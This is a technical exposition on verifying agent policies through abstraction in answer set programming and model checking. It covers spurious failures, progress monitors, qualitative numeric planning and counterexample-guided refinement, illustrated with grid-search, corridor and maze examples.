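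The extra rules fail when two facts depend negatively on each other. For example, a program might choose the layout with the rule above and its reverse, obsAt(X, Y) ← not free(X, Y). In most layouts, a region has both free cells and obstacles, but the extra rules cannot derive both facts together. One optional rule would derive "free" from "obstacle" and another "obstacle" from "free", and an answer set cannot contain facts that justify each other only in a circle. For such pairs, the procedure deletes the negated condition instead of making it positive, so a region of several cells may be free, contain an obstacle, or both.

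### Why no solution is lost

Saribatur and colleagues prove that every answer set I of the original program Π has a counterpart in the abstract program Πᵐ. The counterpart is m(I), where m replaces each value with its group, plus auxiliary facts that record which case applies to which groups. Saribatur and Eiter prove the corresponding theorem for omission, where the counterpart is I without the omitted facts.

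The argument for merging has two parts, the first of which shows that m(I) violates no abstract rule. An optional rule cannot be violated. If the conditions of an ordinary rule are true in m(I), each positive condition is true of at least one member of the groups concerned, and each negated condition is true of all of them. In case I, any combination of members satisfies the relation, so the original rule applies to these members and its conclusion is in I, which puts the corresponding abstract conclusion in m(I). The procedure has to separate repeated variables first because otherwise different members might satisfy two conditions that require the same member.

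The second part shows that the abstract program can derive every fact in m(I) without circular reasoning. The original program derives the facts of I in some order, and each step has an abstract version, either ordinary or optional. Following the original order avoids circular reasoning except where the procedure has turned a negated condition into a positive one. The special treatment of mutually dependent facts handles that exception.

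So if the abstract program has no answer set, neither does the original. When the program searches for failing runs, the lack of an answer set means that the policy works.

### When the abstract robot does nothing

Optional rules are a particular problem when they choose the agent's actions. If the abstraction makes a condition of a policy rule uncertain, the procedure turns the rule into {goTo(X, Y, T)} ← …, and the solver can leave out the move. The inertia rule then keeps the robot where it is. This can happen at every step, so the abstract check reports a failure even if the policy always works. Saribatur and Eiter point out that such a rule is correct, in the sense that it loses no original run, but undesirable.

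One remedy is to leave the facts that the policy rule depends on unmerged, so that the rule stays ordinary. Another is to keep the requirement that the robot choose exactly one target. The 2018 paper does this in its abstract version of the search, where R stands for a region:

- 1 {goTo(R, T) : R is a region} 1 ← not seen(T), not caught(T)
- goTo(R, T) ← seen(T), not caught(T), pAt(R, T)
- {caught(T)} ← rAt(R, T), pAt(R, T)
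- {seen(T)} ← pAt(R, T)

Here pAt(R, T) means that the person is in region R. "Caught" is optional, as in the goal rule, because the robot and the person may be in different cells of the same region. The robot must now choose a region at every step, but it can keep choosing the region it is already in because the program no longer contains the farthest points.

Requiring at least one choice is safe, but a higher minimum can leave the abstract program with no answer set, and the check then wrongly passes the policy. This happens, for example, when a rule requires the agent to choose at least two targets and the engineer merges all the targets into one, which leaves only one abstract choice. Saribatur and colleagues therefore relax the minimum so that the solver must make either enough choices from single-member groups to meet the original minimum or at least one choice from a larger group.

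### The tools

The group built three prototypes that construct abstract programs and refine them automatically. Each repeatedly searches for an abstract answer set, checks whether it matches an answer set of the original program, and restores some detail if it does not.

| Tool | Kind of abstraction | Input | Output if the original program has an answer set | Output if it has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
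| ASPARO | Drops facts | A program without variables and the facts to drop at first | An abstract answer set that matches an original one, and the facts still dropped | A set of kept facts that is enough to show that there is no answer set |
| DASPAR | Merges values of one kind, such as tables | A program with variables, the initial groups and the kind of value to merge | An abstract answer set that matches an original one, and the refined groups | Groups for which the abstract program has no answer set either |
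| mDASPAR | Merges rows and columns together into square regions | The same, plus the size of the grid | As for DASPAR, with the grid divided into regions | As for DASPAR, with the grid divided into regions |

If the input program searches for failing runs, each of its answer sets is a real failing run of the chosen length. If it has no answer set, the final abstraction contains enough detail to prove that the policy works. Saribatur and Eiter call the facts that ASPARO keeps in this case a blocker set.

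DASPAR normally begins with all the values in a single group. In one example, three blocks stand on several tables, and the agent must stack them in a given order on table t₁. DASPAR separates t₁ and leaves the other tables merged. The resulting plan has four moves, in which the agent puts the middle block on some other table, puts the bottom block on t₁, and then stacks the remaining two on top of it. The plan does not specify which other table to use, because any of them works. The user can also tell DASPAR to keep neighbouring values together, or to test only certain facts, such as the agent's actions, when it compares an abstract answer set with the original program.

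mDASPAR handles square grids whose side is a power of two and at least 4. It refines a region by dividing it into four, so a single cell may end up next to a region of 16. The groups of rows then overlap: row 3 may be separate in one part of the grid and belong to rows 1 to 4 in another. mDASPAR therefore treats a relation between two groups as true if it is true for at least one pair of members, which removes case IV. In an earlier version of the 2021 article, Saribatur, Eiter and Schüller (2019), in *Abstraction for Non-Ground Answer Set Programs*, used mDASPAR to check policies for getting through a maze, including the rule of always following the wall on the right.

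The tools still need some manual preparation. For DASPAR, the user has to separate repeated variables of the kind to be merged, state the range of each variable, and combine several comparisons in a rule into one. For mDASPAR, the user must also list rows and columns in matching pairs, because the tool cannot determine which row and column make up a cell.

According to the Vienna Science and Technology Fund's *Learning Abstractions for Generalized Reasoning in AI*, Saribatur, Eiter and Nysret Musliu are working from 2026 to 2029 to automate the choice of abstraction, using methods that learn abstractions of answer set programs from a few instances of a problem. They want the resulting solutions to work for every instance with a similar structure, and plan to test the methods on industrial problems. For the search robot, such a method would learn from a few small grids which details matter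 in grids of any size.

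## Spurious failures and where they come from

A spurious failure is a failing abstract run that the policy cannot produce. Some of these runs combine steps that belong to different original states. Others repeat a loop forever, although the original system can repeat it only a limited number of times.

### Steps that no single run can combine

The abstraction has a step from group A to group B if at least one state in A can step to a state in B. The next step, from B to C, may start from a different state in B, which the agent cannot reach by the first step.

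With the four regions, Saribatur and Eiter encountered a failing abstract run in which the robot first moves within the north-west. In the second step it makes the crossing to the north-east, although the policy would have kept it in the north-west, and in the third it moves within the north-east. They found no original run that matches all three steps.

A 4 by 4 grid shows how this can happen:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
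|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | robot | free | obstacle | free |
| Row 2 | free | free | free | free |
| Row 3 | obstacle | obstacle | free | free |
| Row 4 | person | free | free | free |

From (1,1), the farthest visible points are (1,2) and (2,1). Suppose the robot goes to (1,2). From there it can see only (1,1) and (2,2), which are both in the north-west, so it cannot cross to the north-east. The abstract system has a step from north-west to north-east anyway, because a robot at (2,1) would go along row 2 to (2,4).

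If the robot goes to (2,1) first, the run gets one step further. The robot reaches (2,4), but the abstract run then requires a move within the north-east, and the farthest visible point is (2,1), three cells back. The abstraction includes that step because other states allow it, such as one with the robot at (1,4) and obstacles at (1,3) and (3,4).

No layout allows all three steps if the robot starts at (1,1). After a move of d cells, the robot can see the cell it came from, so until it sees the person, its next move is at least d cells long. To cross to the north-east on its second move, it must first go down column 1, because a first move along row 1 that ends in the north-west stops at an obstacle. The crossing then covers at least n/2 cells, but a move within the north-east covers at most n/2 − 1. Saribatur and Eiter give the same rule, that the agent cannot travel a shorter distance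 than before, as an example of a constraint that can help explain a spurious run.

A spurious run does not show that the policy works. In this layout the policy still fails, because the robot can end up moving between (2,1) and (2,4) forever.

An abstract run can fail in two ways. In the example, the policy has no plan that belongs to the required abstract action. In other cases it has such a plan, but the plan cannot end in the required group of states. This happens in the 3 by 3 search if the engineer groups states by the current view. The abstract robot can go to (3,1), find an obstacle at (3,2), return to (1,1), then follow the same plan to (3,1) and find that the obstacle has disappeared.

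Restoring the missing detail can remove such runs. When Saribatur and Eiter added back the regions of the farthest points and whether those points were at least n/2 away, the three-step run disappeared.

### A corridor with two false loops

Loops are harder to remove. Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of an eight-cell corridor and has to reach cell 8. The environment determines whether each step takes it one or two cells to the right, but never past cell 8. Every run therefore reaches the goal within seven steps.

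If the engineer groups the cells as {1–4}, {5–7} and {8}, the abstract system has these steps before the goal:

| Abstract step | An original step behind it |
|---|---|
| {1–4} → {1–4} | 1 → 2 |
| {1–4} → {5–7} | 4 → 5 |
| {5–7} → {5–7} | 5 → 6 |
| {5–7} → {8} | 7 → 8 |

The abstract robot can stay in {1–4} or {5–7} forever, so the check reports a failure. But the real robot can take the step from {1–4} to itself at most three times, by going through cells 1, 2, 3 and 4. Pnueli (2008), in *Verification of Progress Properties*, describes such a loop as turning into a spiral, in which the original run returns to the same group but not to the same state.

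Splitting the groups does not help much. If the engineer splits {1–4} into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, each half has its own loop. The slowest run visits all eight cells in order, so if any two cells before the goal share a group, the part of the run between them starts and ends in that group and forms an abstract loop. To remove every loop, the engineer must put each of the first seven cells in its own group. Cell 8 must also be alone because a goal group may contain only goal states, so the engineer ends up with the original system.

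The same argument applies to any policy. The abstract check can pass only if no run visits a group twice before reaching the goal, so an engineer can merge states from different runs but not two non-goal states from the same run. The blocks example meets this condition because every move changes the heights of the stacks, and ignoring the labels reduces the number of states to check. The four regions do not meet it if the abstract state records only the robot's region and whether it has caught the person, because that gives only four non-goal groups. A search that takes five or more decisions must then visit some region twice, and the check reports a failure even if the policy always works.

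When runs can be arbitrarily long, no finite number of groups is enough. Pnueli's example is a program that repeatedly subtracts 1 from a natural number y until it reaches 0. The program always stops, but the number of steps depends on the initial value of y and has no upper limit. A finite system that can take more steps than it has states must contain a loop, so it can also run forever. Podelski and Rybalchenko (2005), in *Transition Predicate Abstraction and Fair Termination*, use the same program and point out that however one splits the positive values of y into finitely many groups, at least one group has a step back to itself. An engineer verifying the corridor policy for all lengths at once would face the same problem.

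### Avoiding a bad state is easier to prove

These loops don't cause spurious failures if the policy only has to avoid a bad state. Suppose there is a staircase to the left of cell 1, and the robot must never fall down it. Two groups, the corridor and the staircase, are enough to prove this for a corridor of any length. The abstract robot can loop in the corridor group forever, but no step leads from there to the staircase.

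Pnueli shows that two groups of states are always enough for a true property of this kind. The first group contains all the initial states and no bad ones, and no step leads out of it. The second contains every other state. The first group is hard to find, and Pnueli calls the proof "straightforward but not very useful".

Proving AF goal requires at least as many groups as there are states in the longest run up to the goal. Over-approximation is therefore better suited to showing that an agent never reaches a bad state than to showing that it always reaches its goal. Podelski and Rybalchenko go further and call predicate abstraction, which groups states by chosen predicates, "inherently limited to safety properties", meaning properties that something never happens. That is true of programs whose runs have no maximum length. In a finite system, grouping can still prove AF goal, as it does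 for the blocks, but the engineer may need many more groups.

### Recording progress

An engineer can keep the coarse groups and rule out the false loops with a progress measure. For the corridor, a suitable measure is 8 minus the robot's position. It starts at 7, decreases by 1 or 2 at each step, and cannot go below 0.

Adding the measure itself to the abstract state would separate all the cells again. Kesten and Pnueli (2000), in *Verification by Augmented Finitary Abstraction*, instead add a component called a progress monitor, which changes nothing in the original system. Pnueli's lecture describes how it works:

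1. Choose a measure δ whose values are natural numbers.
2. At each original step, record 1 if δ decreases, 0 if it stays the same, and −1 if it increases.
3. Group the states, but keep this record.
4. Ignore every infinite abstract run in which 1 occurs infinitely often and −1 only finitely often.

The last step cannot hide a real failure, because a natural number cannot decrease infinitely often unless it also increases infinitely often. In the corridor, every step has the record 1, so the check ignores both loops. All the remaining runs reach {8}, so the policy passes with three groups. It would even pass with two groups, {1–7} and {8}.

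The engineer has to record the direction of change before grouping the states, because the abstract step from {1–4} to itself does not show which way the robot moved. The monitor keeps real loops. If the robot's wheels could slip without moving it, the abstract system would have a step from {1–4} to itself with the record 0. The robot could repeat this step forever, and the check would correctly report a failure.

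The distance to the goal is not always a suitable measure. One of Pnueli's programs repeatedly subtracts 2 from a number and then may add 1. A robot that moves two cells forward and then sometimes rolls back one behaves the same way. Its distance to the goal keeps rising and falling, so the rule in step 4 does not exclude the loop. Pnueli adds 1 to the measure whenever the number may be about to increase. With this change, moving forward lowers the robot's measure by 1, and rolling back leaves it unchanged.

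If a program has nested loops, the engineer can add a monitor for each relevant quantity and let the model checker combine them. This is easier than a conventional termination proof, which needs a single measure for the whole program.

The right quantities still have to be found. Kesten and Pnueli prove that a suitable monitor and grouping exist for every true property expressible in temporal logic. For a policy that works in a finite system, one suitable measure is the largest number of plans the agent may still need, but computing it for every state amounts to checking the policy without abstraction. Pnueli ended his lecture with the advice "Never pay too much attention to completeness theorems", and suggested starting with variables that consistently rise or fall within loops. For the search robot that goes to the farthest unvisited point, the number of unvisited cells is a natural choice,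 and it leaves only dead ends to check. No measure can rule out the loops of the robot without a memory, because those loops also exist in the system without abstraction.

Podelski and Rybalchenko wanted to avoid building monitors by hand, so they group pairs of states instead of single states. Each pair consists of an earlier and a later state of the same run. In the corridor, two groups of pairs are enough:

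- The robot has moved to the right but has not reached cell 8.
- The robot has reached cell 8.

A tool then tests whether there can be an infinite sequence of states in which each state and the next form a pair in the first group. No such sequence exists, because the robot cannot keep moving right without reaching cell 8. This proves that every run ends. With finitely many groups of pairs, Ramsey's theorem implies that any infinite run contains an infinite sequence of states whose pairs all belong to the same group, which the test has ruled out.

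The engineer still has to supply the comparisons that define the groups, such as "the position has increased". The tool builds the groups from these, calling a theorem prover once per comparison for each group and each kind of program step. The termination tests themselves are fast. Podelski and Rybalchenko report that a prototype handled over 500 simple loops in a couple of milliseconds.

### Quantities that are either zero or positive

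Planning researchers use the same principle for tasks in which an action must be repeated an unknown number of times. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (Srivastava, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2011) considers problems whose states consist of non-negative numbers. Each action increases or decreases some of these numbers by unknown amounts, and the policy sees only whether each number is zero. Each change must be at least some fixed size, unless it brings the number to zero. Without this requirement, a number could halve at every step and never reach zero.

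One of their examples is clearing snow from a driveway and the walkway leading to it. A shovel removes snow from the walkway. A snow blower removes snow from the driveway but spills some onto the walkway, and the agent can get it to the driveway only when the walkway is clear. Leaving out the trip to the driveway, a policy for this task is:

| Driveway | Walkway | Action | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
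| snow | snow | shovel | no change in the abstract state, or the walkway is clear |
| snow | clear | use the snow blower | snow on both, or only on the walkway |
| clear | snow | shovel | no change in the abstract state, or both are clear |
| clear | clear | none (goal) | |

The abstract system has three loops. The agent might shovel forever with snow on the driveway, shovel forever with the driveway clear, or alternate between the shovel and the snow blower.

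Srivastava and colleagues check such loops with an algorithm called Sieve:

1. Find each set of abstract states that can all reach one another.
2. In one of these sets, find a quantity that some step decreases and no step increases.
3. Remove the steps within the set that decrease this quantity, because the agent cannot take them forever.
4. Repeat until no loops remain or no suitable quantity is left.

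The two states with snow on the driveway form one set. In this set, the shovel decreases the snow on the walkway and the blower increases it, so Sieve can't use the snow on the walkway to rule out loops at first. The snow on the driveway only decreases, so Sieve removes the blower's step back to the state with snow on both. Nothing in the remaining loop increases the snow on the walkway, so Sieve removes that loop. It removes the loop in the state with a clear driveway for the same reason. No loops remain, and the agent stops only at the goal, so the policy works for any initial amount of snow. A planner that generated policies and tested them with Sieve solved the full problem in 0.02 seconds and a problem about collecting trash in 30 seconds.

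Strong cyclic planning assumes that every possible outcome eventually occurs, but Sieve does not. Srivastava and colleagues compare two ways to take down a tower of blocks. Tapping the tower until it topples is a strong cyclic solution, but it fails Sieve's test because an unsuccessful tap changes nothing. Removing one block at a time passes because each move lowers the tower.

The test is exact for these problems. Bonet and Geffner prove in *Qualitative Numerical Planning* (2019) that an infinite abstract run has a counterpart in the original problem unless it decreases some quantity infinitely often and increases it only finitely often. Any loop that Sieve cannot remove is therefore real. The test takes polynomial time in the number of abstract states, but this number can double with each additional quantity.

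The result depends on the amounts being unknown. The robot that moves two cells forward and rolls back at most one always makes progress, but its distance both decreases and increases, so Sieve cannot remove the loop. If the amounts were unknown, the loop could run forever, because the robot might roll back as far as it had come. When the amounts are fixed, a policy that passes the test is still guaranteed to terminate, but one that fails may terminate too, as *Hierarchical Decomposition and Analysis for Generalized Planning* (2022) points out. Srivastava and colleagues note that termination is undecidable when actions change unbounded numbers by exactly 1, because policies can then represent arbitrary programs for a simple but universal type of computer.

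### Possible and guaranteed steps

Progress measures remove false loops, but they do not tell the engineer which of the remaining failures are real. Some abstract systems can confirm a failure by themselves because they record two kinds of step. Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen introduced transition systems of this type in 1988. Shoham and Grumberg (2004), in *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL*, define the two kinds as follows:

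- A step from A to B is possible if at least one state in A has a step to a state in B.
- A step from A to B is guaranteed if every state in A has a step to some state in B.

The possible steps are the ones that the abstract system already had. For AF goal, the check gives one of three answers for each initial group:

| Answer | Condition |
|---|---|
| Yes | Every run of possible steps reaches a goal group. |
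| No | Some infinite run of guaranteed steps stays in groups that contain no goal states. |
| Unknown | Neither condition holds. |

A "no" is reliable without looking for a matching run in the original system, because one can trace guaranteed steps forwards from any state in the initial group.

In the corridor, the step from {1–4} to itself is possible but not guaranteed, because a robot in cell 4 has to leave the group. The same is true of {5–7} and cell 7, so the answer is "unknown". If the wheels can slip, a robot in any of cells 1 to 4 may stay where it is, so the step from {1–4} to itself is guaranteed and the answer is "no".

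The check misses some real failures because it can return "no" for a group only if the policy can fail from every state in it. Suppose the engineer groups the states of the 3 by 3 search by everything the robot has seen. The initial group contains all 26 layouts, including 12 in which the robot always finds the person, so the check returns "unknown". If the engineer splits this group by what row 3 contains, one part consists of the seven layouts with an obstacle at (3,2). In all seven, the robot moves between (1,1) and (3,1) forever, so the check returns "no" for this part. The original grouping is proper, so tracing the abstract run backwards would have confirmed the failure without the split.

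In a faithful abstraction, such as the blocks one, every possible step is also guaranteed, so the answer is never "unknown". Usually, though, many steps are possible but not guaranteed, and the engineer has to split groups to get a definite answer.

Splitting a group can also turn a definite answer into "unknown". Suppose a robot goes through a door that leads to one of two closed rooms, depending on the layout, and the goal is in neither. If both rooms are in one group, the robot is guaranteed to enter that group and stay there, so the answer is "no". If each room is in its own group, the robot isn't guaranteed to enter either group, because each room is behind the door in only some layouts. The answer becomes "unknown", even though the robot still can't reach the goal.

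Shoham and Grumberg solve this by letting a guaranteed step lead to a set of groups. Every state in the first group must have a step to a state in one of those groups. The step through the door then leads to the set containing both rooms. The robot is trapped in either room, so the answer is again "no". The number of these steps can grow exponentially with the number of groups, but Shoham and Grumberg's construction avoids this in many cases.

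## Checking a reported failure and refining the abstraction

A failing abstract run may be spurious, so somebody has to look for a matching run in the original system. If there is none, the place where the match breaks off shows which group is too coarse. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues turned this idea into an automatic procedure for circuits and programs. Applied to a policy, it has four steps:

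1. Choose an initial grouping and build the abstract system.
2. Search the abstract system for a failing run. If there is none, the policy works.
3. Follow the run in the original system. If a matching run exists, report it as a real failure.
4. Otherwise, find the group where the match breaks off, split it so that this run disappears, and return to step 2.

Clarke and colleagues take the first grouping from the program text. Two states share a group if they agree on every condition that appears in the program or the property. For a policy, these would be the goal and the conditions in its rules, such as whether the robot has seen the person. Every split adds at least one group, so the procedure ends after finitely many rounds, at the latest when each state has its own group.

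### Following a run through the original system

Trying the matching runs one at a time could take a very long time, so the tool tracks a set of states at each step. S₁ contains the initial states in the first group of the abstract run. Each later set Sᵢ₊₁ contains the states in the next group that the policy can reach in one step from Sᵢ. If any set is empty, the abstract run is spurious. Otherwise, it has a match, which the tool can find by tracing back from any state in the last set.

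Take the 3 by 3 search with states grouped by the robot's current view, and suppose the check reports a run that begins like this:

| Group in the abstract run | Layouts still possible |
|---|---|
| At (1,1) | 26 |
| At (3,1), with an obstacle at (3,2) | 7 |
| At (1,1) | 7 |
| At (3,1), with (3,2) free and an obstacle at (3,3) | 0 |

The match fails after the third line. The group there has 26 members. The robot can be in 7 of them at this point, and none of these leads to the view in the last line. Another 3 do, which is why the abstract system contains the step, but the robot cannot be in any of them. The remaining 16 do not matter. A split removes the run if it separates the 7 from the 3.

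If the tool separates the 7 layouts from the other 19, it can report a real failure in the next round, because the robot goes back and forth between (1,1) and (3,1) in all 7.

### When the failing run is a loop

A run that violates AF goal never ends, so the abstract check reports it as a loop, possibly after some initial steps. The original system may be able to go round this loop a few times and then have to leave it, so following the loop once is not enough to confirm the failure.

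Clarke and colleagues prove that m + 1 rounds are sufficient, where m is the number of original states in the smallest group on the loop. The tool writes the loop out m + 1 times and follows the resulting finite run. If a match reaches the end, it has visited the smallest group m + 1 times and must have been in one of its states twice. The agent can then repeat everything between those two visits forever, so the failure is real. If no match reaches the end, the loop is spurious.

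In the eight-cell corridor, where the robot moves one or two cells to the right at each step, the abstract robot can stay in {1–4} forever. That group has four states, so the tool writes out the loop five times. The sets of reachable cells are {1}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4} and the empty set. Four copies would not have shown that the loop is spurious, because the fourth set is not empty.

Without this bound, a tool might continue until the sets start to repeat. That can take exponentially long if the original system has several loops of different lengths. With loops of 2, 3 and 5 rounds, for example, the sets may repeat only every 30 rounds.

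The bound is still impractical when every group on the loop is very large, as can happen in a search of an 8 by 8 grid. In that search, the engineer can stop after 63 decisions because the robot must have repeated a position by then.

As a shortcut, Clarke and colleagues' tool looks for any failing run among the original states in the reported run's groups before it writes out the loop. This wastes some time when it finds nothing, but a spurious run often lies close to a real failure. For example, the run in the table above is spurious, but its groups also contain the real loop between (1,1) and (3,1).

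For the corridor, the procedure reaches the right answer, but only after five splits that rebuild the original system. The last set before the break is {4}, so the tool separates cell 4 from cells 1 to 3, then cell 3 from cells 1 and 2, and so on. A progress measure would have made these splits unnecessary.

### Which split to make

Clarke and colleagues describe a state by the values of several variables and group the values of each small set of variables separately. Separating two values of one variable therefore affects every combination in which they occur, so removing a spurious run can require dividing a group into more than two parts. Two would always be enough if a tool could divide the group arbitrarily. In one of their examples, a group covers the values 3, 4 and 5 of one variable and 7, 8 and 9 of another. One way of removing the spurious run cuts this group into six parts, while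 a better choice needs only four.

Finding the split with the fewest parts is NP-hard because some states, like the 16 layouts above, could go on either side. If the tool always puts these states with the misleading ones, it can find the coarsest split consistent with that choice in polynomial time. This split may have more parts than necessary, but it always removes the run.

The largest test was a multimedia processor that Fujitsu was developing, with about 10,000 lines of code and 500 one-bit storage elements. Two other versions of the model checker could not handle it. The new tool found a subtle error in the design after three refinements. Clarke and colleagues also compared the new tool on seven smaller designs with a standard method that only removes variables irrelevant to the property. The new tool was about 40 times faster on the largest of these and four times faster on a PCI bus,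 but hardly faster on some of the others.

### Why a step breaks under a policy

Under a policy, a step can break because the required transition does not exist, as in a circuit, or because the policy selects no plan for the required abstract action. Saribatur and Eiter point out that the cause of a break gives hints about which facts to restore.

In the 3 by 3 search, the policy selects the required plan, but the plan cannot lead to the next view. The engineer has to restore a fact that affects the plan's result, in this case the obstacle's position.

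In the three-step run over the four regions, the policy selects no suitable plan, so the abstract state omits information the policy uses to choose its target. Grouping states only if they have the same plans would prevent this kind of break, but it requires more groups.

Saribatur and Eiter restored the missing information with two facts, the region of the farthest visible point and whether that point is at least n/2 cells away. With the first fact, the abstract robot can no longer move to an arbitrary region. The second links each move to the next. For a robot that starts at (1,1), the crossing is a long move, so the abstract state before it has the value "far". After the crossing, the robot can see the cell it came from, so the value is still "far". A move within the north-east would require "near", so the abstract system has no such third step unless the robot has seen the person.

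This argument depends on the starting corner. In a 4 by 4 grid, a robot that starts at (2,2) may go to (1,2), cross one cell to (1,3), and then go to (2,3). If the initial group also contains such states, the distance fact alone does not exclude a run with a short crossing. The engineer can exclude it by giving (1,1) its own group.

In 2018, Saribatur and Eiter did all of this refinement by hand. They found that the abstract program easily produced candidate failures, and that checking a candidate was faster than searching the original program. They pointed out that, in the worst case, the search has to go through every spurious failure before finding a real one. If the policy works, there is no real failure, so the refinement has to eliminate all the spurious ones.

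### Finding the broken rule automatically

The later tools for answer set programs, DASPAR and mDASPAR, carry out the check and the refinement themselves. To test an abstract answer set, they constrain the original program to answer sets that match it. A matching set must contain at least one original fact for every fact in the abstract set, and no original fact that maps to an abstract fact outside it. If the constrained program has an answer set, the reported failure is real.

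If it has none, the failure is spurious, but this result alone does not tell the tool what to split. Saribatur and colleagues therefore construct a debugging program in which the solver may break the original rules in three ways:

- It may leave out the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are true.
- It may ignore a constraint.
- It may make a fact true although no rule supports it.

Each violation carries a penalty, and the solver searches for a match with the lowest total penalty. The violations in this match show where the abstract answer set conflicts with the original program, and the values in them are candidates for splitting. Facts that depend on one another in a circle must not also depend on a negated condition, or the debugging program may have no answer set either.

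DASPAR can use this information in two ways. It can try every grouping that has one more group than the current one, count the violations for each, and choose a grouping with the fewest. Or it can take the values mentioned in the violations and either isolate them or separate those that occur in the same violation.

Checking a single reported failure can be as hard as solving the original problem. For programs with variables, Saribatur and colleagues proved that deciding whether an abstract answer set is spurious is coNEXP-complete, the same complexity as deciding whether such a program has no answer set. If the number of arguments in each fact has a fixed limit, both problems are Π₂ᵖ-complete.

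### Splitting a region into four

mDASPAR refines a grid only by dividing square regions into four, so the debugging program just has to identify the region to divide. The rest of the grid stays unchanged, whereas separating two rows would affect every region that contains them.

Sarıbatur illustrates this with an 8 by 8 grid in which obstacles enclose some free cells in the lower left. The program requires every free cell to be reachable from the upper left corner, so it has no answer set. mDASPAR starts with four regions and proceeds as follows:

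1. It finds an abstract answer set in which the robot can reach the upper left, upper right and lower left regions.
2. It runs a simple debugging program that records only which rules the solver breaks. The cheapest match breaks two of them: the rule that a free neighbour of a reachable cell is also reachable, and the constraint that every free cell must be reachable.
3. It runs a second debugging program that records the cells as well, but only for these two rules. The violations point to the lower left and lower right regions.
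4. It picks one of the two at random, the lower left, and divides it into four squares of 2 by 2 cells.

The tool repeats these steps until the abstract program has no answer set. In one final abstraction, six of the obstacles around the enclosed area each have their own cell, while most of the grid remains in large regions.

The two-phase approach keeps the search for the lowest-penalty match manageable, since a program that records every cell from the start has far more possibilities to compare. Breaking a rule at a cell that is already separate adds an extra penalty of 20, which steers the solver toward violations in regions that the tool can still divide. Ignoring a constraint carries a smaller penalty than breaking an ordinary rule, because in these problems the constraints are what make a solution impossible.

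### Checking one time step at a time

When the abstract answer set describes a run, the tool does not have to match all of it at once. If the first few steps have no counterpart in the original system, the whole run is spurious. Saribatur and colleagues use this in mDASPAR:

1. Start with i = 1.
2. Look for an original run that matches the abstract one up to time i. It must obey every rule before time i and may break rules only at time i.
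3. If the cheapest match breaks a rule, stop and refine. Otherwise, increase i by one and repeat.

This corresponds to the sets S₁, S₂, … in the procedure for circuits, except that the solver searches for a match at each stage instead of computing all the states the agent could be in. It is valid when the program's facts up to time i depend only on decisions up to time i, as they do in programs that describe actions and their effects.

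Some programs have no time steps, such as one that finds a route by choosing a set of moves and requiring that they connect. For these programs, mDASPAR can restore full detail in one region while leaving the others coarse, and test the abstract answer set against this partly detailed version. If it finds no conflict in any single region, it tries two regions at a time, and so on.

### Unsolvable grid problems

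Sarıbatur tested the methods on grid problems that have no solution, with ten instances of each. The aim was to find out how much detail mDASPAR needs to show this. The problems were:

- reaching every free cell;
- completing a Sudoku;
- a knight's tour, in which a chess knight visits every permitted square once and returns to its starting square;
- visiting every cell of a grid with obstacles without entering any cell twice.

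She wrote the last problem in two ways, as a plan with up to 30 time steps and as a set of moves without times.

Her measure of detail gives more weight to smaller regions. In an 8 by 8 grid, it is 0 for the initial four regions and about 0.89 when every cell is separate. The last column of the table gives this measure for the coarsest abstraction she found that still shows the problem is unsolvable.

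| Problem | Check | Average number of splits | Average detail | Coarsest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching every cell | All at once | 5.4 | 0.227 | 0.208 |
| | Two-phase | 5.5 | 0.233 | |
| Sudoku | All at once | 6.5 | 0.696 | 0.371 |
| | Two-phase | 4.3 | 0.476 | |
| Knight's tour | Two-phase | 14.3 | 0.643 | 0.245 |
| | Region by region | 10.1 | 0.442 | |
| Visiting every cell, with times | Two-phase | 16.2 | 0.708 | 0.360 |
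| | Step by step | 16.3 | 0.712 | |
| Visiting every cell, without times | Two-phase | 15.7 | 0.693 | 0.317 |
| | Region by region | 13.0 | 0.569 | |

mDASPAR came close to the coarsest abstraction for reachability, where the program leaves nothing to choose. For the knight's tour and for visiting every cell, it kept much more detail than necessary. One reason is that the solver had 50 seconds to find the cheapest set of violations and often had to settle for a more expensive one, which could direct the next split to the wrong region.

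Checking region by region helped in both problems where Sarıbatur tried it. Checking step by step made no difference to the average level of detail, but the comparison is incomplete because the averages leave out sixteen two-phase runs that ran out of memory.

Sarıbatur also asked ten doctoral students in computer science to mark the part of each grid that explained why the problem had no solution. In the reachability problems, most of mDASPAR's abstractions resembled the students' answers. In the problems that required visiting every cell, most students marked two dead-end cells, but mDASPAR also had to separate the cells around them before the abstract program became unsolvable. Some students took "explanation" to mean a way to fix the problem, and marked a single obstacle whose removal would make it solvable.

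A coarse result like this applies to more than one grid. The abstract program contains only the abstract facts, so moving the starting point or the obstacles within a region does not change the conclusion as long as those facts stay the same.

### Testing policies in mazes

In the experiment closest to the missing-person search, an agent has to find its way through a maze. Sarıbatur generated 20 mazes and tested two policies in each. Under the right-hand rule, the agent follows the wall on its right. Under the naive policy, it goes right if it can, and otherwise down, left or up, in that order. The program searches each maze for a failing run.

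The initial abstraction kept the agent's starting point separate and merged the rest of the maze into regions. mDASPAR checked each failing run one time step at a time and based each refinement on the first abstract answer set it found. Checking several answer sets might have found a real failure sooner, but the tool would then have stopped with an abstraction that still contained spurious failures, and Sarıbatur wanted faithful abstractions.

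| Policy | Fails | Works | Average number of splits | Average detail | Average detail in the best results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 16 mazes | 4 mazes | 7.2 | 0.391 | 0.362 |
| Right-hand rule | 6 mazes | 14 mazes | 12.5 | 0.630 | 0.599 |

All the final abstractions were faithful. The right-hand rule needed more detail because it leads the agent through more of the maze, and the abstraction has to show the cells that determine the agent's path. Some splits still refined irrelevant parts of the grid.

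In this experiment, the search for failing runs, the checks and the splits were automatic. Sarıbatur wrote the policies and the maze as logic programs in the form the tool requires, and chose the initial abstraction and the checking method.

Abstraction is useful here because it shows which parts of the maze are responsible for the result. These results do not show that it saves time, since both policies are deterministic and in a known maze one can follow the agent until it reaches the goal or repeats a state. Sarıbatur describes the evaluation as a test of whether abstraction helps to analyse a problem, and notes that the current approach does not scale to large grids. Comparing regions of different sizes and checking candidates in the original grid both come to require too much computation.

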